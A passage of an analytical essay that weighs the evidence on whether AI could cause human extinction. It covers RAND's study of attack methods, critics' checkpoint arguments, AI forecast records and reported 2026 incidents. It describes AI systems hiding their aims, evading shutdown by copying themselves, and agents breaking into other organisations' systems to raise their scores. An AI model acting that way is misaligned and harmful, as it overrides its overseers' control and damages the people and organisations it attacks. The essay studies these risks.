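The team was less sure about disease. A germ that killed 99.99% of people would leave over 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could be enough to revive the species. Food wouldn't run out at first, since three months of stored food for 8 billion people would last 800,000 people 2,500 years if it didn't spoil and they could reach it. But the team thought someone could probably design a combination of germs that killed nearly everyone infected. The attacker would then have to find the communities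 that had cut themselves off. The team couldn't determine whether this was a likely extinction risk and couldn't rule it out, according to the report as quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025).

Altering the climate came closest to disproving the hypothesis. Vermeer thinks people could survive ordinary warming by moving towards the poles. But industry can make gases that trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the air for hundreds or thousands of years. According to Vermeer, a few hundred million tonnes of these gases, less than the mass of plastic made in a year, would make the whole Earth uninhabitable. In the report, the team calls this "a true extinction threat", but they weren't sure what an AI would contribute to it.

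The three cases differ mainly in how much dispersal helps. Dispersal is an excellent defence against bombs, because they hit particular places. It helps against germs only where people stay out of contact, and it hardly helps if the whole atmosphere changes. The numbers of survivors in the first two cases may be too reassuring because, according to the report, an attacker could combine methods, and a small surviving population would be much more vulnerable to the next disaster, even a natural one.

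Vermeer's team concluded that none of these extinctions could happen by accident. An AI would need four things to cause one.

- It would have to have extinction as an objective.
- It would have to control the physical systems involved, such as weapons or chemical plants.
- It would have to persuade people to help it, and hide what it was doing.
- It would have to keep running after the people who maintained it were dead.

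Vermeer thinks someone could plausibly build such a system, perhaps without meaning to. He still opposes stopping AI development, because people care a great deal about the benefits. The study neither supports nor contradicts that advice, because the team didn't estimate how likely an AI is to have all four capabilities, and nobody can weigh the benefits against the danger without that estimate.

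### An adversary that can respond

The Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns on these dangers, objected in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* that an advanced AI wouldn't have to choose from RAND's three methods, and that the RAND team was trying to guess the plans of something much smarter than themselves. The group also argues that the AI wouldn't need to kill everyone at the start. In 1940, the Netherlands, a country of 9 million, surrendered after German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, or roughly one in every 8,000 of the population. The group says an AI that took control in a similar way could cause extinction later, by any means and at any speed.

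The point about control is a good one, because the hardest problem RAND identified for an attacker, reaching the last isolated communities, gets much easier if nobody is left to interrupt the search. But the Dutch surrendered partly because they expected most of their people to live under occupation. People who knew that surrender meant death would have much less reason to give up, so the AI would also have to hide its aim. A commenter complained that the reply shifts the question from extinction to loss of control and never describes a workable method. The Observatory admits that its scenario is speculative.

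The record of adaptation to natural disasters may not carry over to an intelligent attacker. Bangladesh had decades between its worst cyclones, satellites that showed the next one coming, and a government that survived each time. Its defences also didn't alter the cyclones' behaviour. An intelligent attacker could strike without warning, destroy the institutions that organise a response, and look for a way around each new defence. Human attackers can already do some of this, so falling deaths from floods are poor evidence about how well people would cope with a designed germ. But even an intelligent attacker needs factories, electricity and time, and people who notice the attack can adapt too.

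Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that a case for extinction needs separate evidence that an AI could start a disaster, that it would spread around the world, that nobody would manage to stop it, and that adaptation and recovery would fail. Few forecasts of extinction meet that standard. They also describe a danger in which people gradually hand over decisions to AI until they can't take them back. This would be an existential catastrophe without extinction. Simon's mechanism hardly applies to it, because there might be no shortage or sudden loss, and so little reason for people to respond until it was too late.

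### Chances to intervene

Some critics answer that people would have many chances to stop a dangerous AI before it got that far. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) combines several critics' remarks into what it calls the checkpoints argument. People would first have to build a superintelligence, a system far better than humans at nearly every kind of thinking. Steven Pinker's advice, if a computer like that would be a threat, is "don't build one". After building it, people would still have to give up control of the resources it needs, automate the whole economy, let it near weapons of mass destruction, and fail to turn it off.

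Swoboda and colleagues think the later checkpoints offer little protection. A superintelligence could earn money on financial markets, break into military networks, and copy itself to many places before anyone tried to switch it off. They see more hope in not building it, but that requires people to recognise the danger in time and agree to stop. AI models have developed abilities that their makers didn't predict, and companies that compete for profit have a reason to play down risks. In 2023 an open letter asked AI laboratories to pause the training of their most powerful systems for six months, and Swoboda and colleagues note that none did.

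Their case against the later checkpoints depends heavily on the definition. Once they assume a system that beats people at planning, persuasion and hacking, they have almost assumed that people couldn't control it. The later checkpoints might work well against a system that was excellent at some of these and poor at others. The failed pause is also limited evidence, because companies that ignored a letter about a possible danger might act differently after an AI had visibly done great harm.

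The checkpoints argument also has a gap, since people may not intervene when they have the chance. Like the stages of Trump's campaign, the checkpoints aren't independent, because people who wrongly believe the system is harmless may let it through every one. Five checkpoints give much more protection than one only if different people watch them and look for different signs.

RAND offers some support for one of the later checkpoints. The neuroscientist Blake Richards and his co-authors argued in 2023 that a superintelligence would want to preserve humanity because people supply its electricity and chips. RAND's team concluded that an AI that killed everyone would have to survive without human maintainers, and thought the infrastructure AI now depends on would almost certainly shut down if a pandemic killed enough people. An AI that wanted to keep running would therefore have a strong reason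 to wait until robots could do the maintenance. But this protection would weaken as automation improved, and it wouldn't restrain an AI that didn't care about its own survival or a person who used AI to help spread a disease.

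## AI forecasts compared with deployed systems

Some critics treat the experience of hundreds of millions of people with weaker AI systems as evidence against forecasts of extinction, although nobody has yet had to defend against a superintelligent attacker. The journalist Kevin Roose said in 2024 that AI safety advocates had a "crying wolf problem", because companies kept releasing new models and the predicted disaster didn't come.

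The charge would be serious if the people who gave the warnings had predicted a catastrophe from those particular models, or by a date that has now passed.

### Who cried wolf

The usual example is GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in February 2019 and at first declined to release in full. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) lists misleading news articles, impersonation, abusive posts and spam as dangers, but not extinction. OpenAI called withholding the full model an experiment and admitted it wasn't sure the decision was right. It released larger versions over the following months. When it published the full model, it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far", though it expected more misuse if later models wrote more reliably. Oren Etzioni, whose institute had also released a model in stages, told MIT Technology Review that he applauded the intention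 but questioned the fanfare.

Etzioni's complaint seems fair, since GPT-2 sometimes described fires burning under water. The episode was at most a false alarm about spam. That alarm came slightly too early, because people now use much better models to write phishing messages.

The open letters of 2023 were about more serious dangers. The March letter asked for a six-month training pause, which no laboratory carried out. In May, leading researchers signed a one-sentence statement that called for making the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, quotes the statement and disputes it. Neither letter gave a date for a catastrophe or claimed that an existing model could cause one. Geoffrey Hinton, who signed the May statement, said that year that AI might become smarter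 than people within 5 to 20 years, so his forecast can't fail until 2043.

Some policy proposals are better examples for the critics. In 2023 The Future Society, a non-profit group, proposed strict controls on a class of models that it thought could threaten humanity's existence if they were badly misaligned. The class included models that anyone could already download, which turned out not to pose that threat. The proposal was a precaution rather than a prediction of disaster, but including those models made the warning sound more urgent than it was.

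A warning with no date can't fail, so the fact that it hasn't failed since 2023 isn't evidence that the people who gave it were right. The AI forecasts that have clearly failed are mostly predictions of rapid progress. *2025 in AI predictions* rates as mostly false Elon Musk's claim that AI would probably be smarter than any single human by 2025. It rates as false another forecaster's 60% chance that an OpenAI model would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), a mathematician at Anthropic claimed in November 2026 to have proved one of those problems, the Riemann hypothesis, with the company's model Claude. If the proof is correct, the forecast was about a year too early and named the wrong company.

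Some recent warnings have dates. Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, said in November 2026 that there was "a reasonable chance" that within six months a disaster would kill very large numbers of people or someone would overthrow the government. Mother Jones calls this an outlier even among people who worry about AI, most of whom expect such extreme risks to be a few years away. If May 2027 passes without either event, that should count against him, but how much depends on what he meant by "reasonable". If he meant 50%, his forecast made a quiet six months half as probable as a forecast that gave these events no chance. If he meant 10%, his forecast made it nine-tenths as probable, so a quiet six months would be only weak evidence against him.

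### AI 2027's record so far

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) contains forecasts that are much easier to check. It describes in detail how AI could learn to automate programming in 2027, speed up AI research and become superintelligent within the year. In one ending, developers race ahead and AI kills everyone in 2030, while in the other they slow down and keep control. The forecasters considered 2027 the most likely year for human-level AI, but their median dates were somewhat later.

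In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project graded its own forecasts and estimated that overall progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as it had predicted. At that pace, something expected to take 12 months would take about 18 months.

| Prediction | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified (repairing real software), mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
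| Leading company's annualised revenue, late 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| A leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's head start over its rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

The best software score was already 72% when the forecast was made, and it rose by 2.5 points instead of the predicted 13, so the miss is larger than the final score suggests. The overall grade also depends on the averaging method. A simple average of the individual predictions gives 75%, but almost half of those were about computing power, so the graders preferred to average by category. They judged most of the story's descriptive predictions to be on schedule, including one that AI agents would be impressive but unreliable. Such predictions are easier to get right, and the graders had written them themselves.

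Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead raised the estimated pace to between 70% and 90% in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026). Some of the change may come from a different selection of predictions. They dropped the predictions of mid-2025 test scores, which had done badly, but also the late-2025 forecasts of computing power, which had mostly done well. They called the chapter on mid-2026 "more of a miss", mainly because China's government hadn't merged the country's AI projects as the story had predicted it would. They also said their current forecasts assume AI will develop as fast as is technically feasible. If governments or companies deliberately slow it down, these forecasts, like the conditional projections of famine and Ebola, won't be properly tested.

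The latest update depends heavily on one investigation. Four researchers from METR, the organisation that tests AI systems, spent 11 weeks at Anthropic. They estimated that since October 2025 the company's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast as before on a combined index of test scores, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR guessed that AI itself was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. This leaves an acceleration due to AI of

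1 + (0.8 × 0.9) = 1.72

or about 1.7 times the old rate. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate that this puts AI's contribution five months ahead of the story. All of them now expect that in 2027 AI will probably be able to replace a company's entire human research staff, unless people deliberately slow it down.

They may have moved too far. In August even their most aggressive model gave less than a 4% chance to an acceleration this large by November, so either the model or the measurement may be wrong. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check it. Mother Jones reports that OpenAI published richer data about its own models the same month and found only a small increase on a similar measure. AI's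 contribution to research had also been well behind the story's schedule in August, and a measure that goes from well behind to well ahead in three months isn't very precise.

The AI Futures Project's forecasters pushed their dates back over 2025. In April 2026 Kokotajlo brought his median for automated programming forward from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), and in November the group moved its dates forward again. Critics might compare these changes with Prince Charles's successive deadlines, but the forecasters revised their dates before the deadlines passed, in both directions, and published their reasons. Forecasters should do this, although dates that move so often deserve wide margins of error.

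*AI 2027* has predicted the speed of AI progress fairly well so far. That record doesn't test its deadly ending, which also requires an AI that is willing and able to kill everyone.

### Forecasts of slow progress

Sceptics have also made forecasts for specific dates, and several look inaccurate. For example, superforecasters in the 2022 tournament greatly underestimated AI's progress in mathematics. By November 2026, Mother Jones was describing the leading models as superhuman at mathematics and parts of theoretical physics. It's no longer reasonable to argue that AI is safe because it can't do difficult reasoning.

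People who worry about AI have underestimated it as well. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi recalls that the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt expected AI to speed up research by a factor of 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. If METR's estimate is right, the actual speedup was well above that range.

Forecasts for 2025, by contrast, were too high. Respondents to one survey expected a score of 88% on the software test by the end of the year, but the best model reached 81%. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that forecasters overshot on other tests too, but suggests they shouldn't change their views much. Because forecasts were too low in 2022 and too high in 2025, a reader can't correct the next one just by assuming it will err in the same direction as the last.

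Epoch AI also points out that people can expect high test scores and still think human-level AI is far away, because they doubt that the tests measure real work. High scores refute sceptics who predicted low ones, but not those who predicted that good scores would make little difference outside the test.

*My AI Predictions for 2027* makes the sceptical prediction that, by the end of 2027, nothing particularly scary will have happened and AI still won't be "meaningfully self-improving". The second part looks doubtful if AI has caused most of a near doubling in Anthropic's progress. But Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish, in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), says METR also concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training a model on its own. The sceptic could therefore be judged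 right or wrong depending on the meaning of "meaningfully", just as Christiano could with "reasonable".

Anthropic has made a prediction that will provide a better test within months. It expects "powerful AI", roughly a system as capable as a Nobel prize winner in most fields, by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* defines the prediction more precisely and puts its probability at about 6%. One result won't settle much, though. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) concludes that too few forecasts of human-level AI have come due to check anyone's calibration.

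### AI as a normal technology

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world but took decades to do it. Their scepticism doesn't depend on AI staying weak. They separate three steps that people often run together: researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, and people and organisations change how they work to use them. Each step can only happen so fast, and the last is usually the slowest.

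About forty years passed between the first electric power stations and large gains in factory productivity. Owners who only replaced a steam engine with an electric motor gained little. To gain more, they had to redesign the whole factory around small motors and retrain the workers. Adoption is even slower where mistakes can kill. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a tool for predicting sepsis that did well in its maker's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases when researchers checked it in hospitals.

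If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, slow adoption gives insurers, courts and regulators time to respond to failures. A company would try an AI system on small tasks before giving it important ones, so its failures would first appear where people could survive them. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect people to keep control through ordinary means such as audits, limits on access and systems that shut down when something goes wrong. They would rather strengthen these defences than try to build a model that nobody could misuse.

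The evidence on adoption is mixed. The essay cites survey data from 2024 in which 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but it assisted with only 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours. Agents that operate a computer for ordinary users also struggled to attract many customers in 2025, as *AI 2027* had predicted. Researchers, too, seem to expect a long delay between capability and full adoption. In a survey that Sarma and colleagues discuss, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, but the median for the full automation of labour was 2116. Those dates are unstable, however, since the median for full automation had been 2164 in a survey a year earlier.

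Revenue has grown much faster than the comparison with electricity would suggest. Lifland and colleagues report that Anthropic's annualised revenue has grown tenfold a year for several years, though they expect this to slow soon. Programmers are among the heaviest users, which Narayanan and Kapoor's account can explain, because a programmer can test code in seconds and no regulator has to approve it. Revenue also measures what customers spend, which may rise long before they reorganise their work. Mother Jones notes that the effects of AI are sometimes harder to see in data on real-world applications than in tests.

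The theory is weakest for AI research itself, because a laboratory can use a new model on the day it finishes training, without waiting for hospitals or banks to adopt it. According to The Indian Express, METR found that unreleased models were responsible for much of the acceleration at Anthropic, where staff with access to the most capable one reported being about 12 times as productive. That figure comes from informal polls and may be unreliable. In an earlier randomised trial by METR, programmers took longer when they could use AI. Even if the staff are right, progress sped up much less than their productivity did. METR estimated that it was 1.9 times as fast.

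So institutions may have decades to adapt to AI in hospitals and much less time for what happens inside a few companies. Slow adoption would still offer some protection against extinction. As RAND's study found, an AI that killed everyone would have to control physical systems and keep them running, and robots and factories spread more slowly than software.

### The incidents of 2026

In 2026, AI agents from more than one leading laboratory accessed other organisations' computer systems without authorisation. People contained the incidents, and developers paused some of their training and testing while they improved their safeguards. OpenAI also withdrew a planned model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of what thezvi calls alignment failures (*AI #188*). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a voluntary worldwide slowdown. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, but Jensen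 Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia and President Trump did not, according to The Indian Express.

People who fear extinction see these incidents as an early form of the behaviour they predicted. Mother Jones describes the best-known one, an attack on the AI company Hugging Face, as showing that the models tend to put a good test score ahead of their designers' wishes. This weakens one of Thorstad's arguments, that the best examples of misplaced goals come from very simple systems, because these models were among the most capable in the world. Their developers had also spent years studying this kind of failure.

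Sceptics can answer that the incidents were familiar security failures. The agents were acting to raise their scores and showed no sign of seeking power over people. People noticed, stopped the agents and changed their own procedures, which is how Narayanan and Kapoor expect institutions to learn. Richards and colleagues predicted in 2023 that people would see warning signs well before AI posed an extinction risk, and a sceptic can count these incidents among those signs.

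Both readings fit the facts, partly because they concern different questions. The incidents are good evidence that capable agents will sometimes break rules to reach a goal, and critics who called that science fiction were wrong. They also show that companies will sometimes stop work even when this hurts them, which counts against the expectation of a reckless race. But a pause in some work after an incident is much easier than a long halt that every competitor has to join. The damage also fell far short of the trillion dollars in Carlsmith's fourth step, let alone the permanent loss of control in his fifth.

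### Why safe use today can't measure later risk

Suppose that the chance of an AI system causing extinction is

a × s

where a is the chance that it would try and s is the chance that it would succeed if it did. For the systems people use today, s is close to zero. Humanity would almost certainly have survived them whether a was one in a billion or one in two, so its survival is almost no evidence about a.

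Harmless use is evidence about ordinary behaviour. If a system has done no serious harm in n independent uses, its rate of serious harm is below about 3/n, with 95% confidence. For a billion uses, that is 3 in a billion. This is reassuring about the same system doing the same kind of work, but it is weak evidence about a more capable successor or about a situation in which a system could take control. None of the billion uses included such a situation, so a system that behaved well only while people could stop it would have the same record.

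Contained incidents show only that the defences were good enough for those agents. The next agents may be better at getting past them, and the defences may also improve, but counting incidents can't show which is improving faster. The count also leaves out incidents that nobody noticed, and it may rise simply because companies run more agents or watch them more closely.

A more useful test would give successive models the same tasks under the same safeguards, and record how often each model broke the rules and how hard it was to stop. If more capable models broke the rules less often, the sceptics would have evidence that training was making AI safer, whereas if they did so more often, extrapolating from today's contained incidents would understate the danger. Either result would be better evidence than another year of uneventful use, though neither would give a probability of extinction.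 Such tests are becoming harder to run. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure as they improve.
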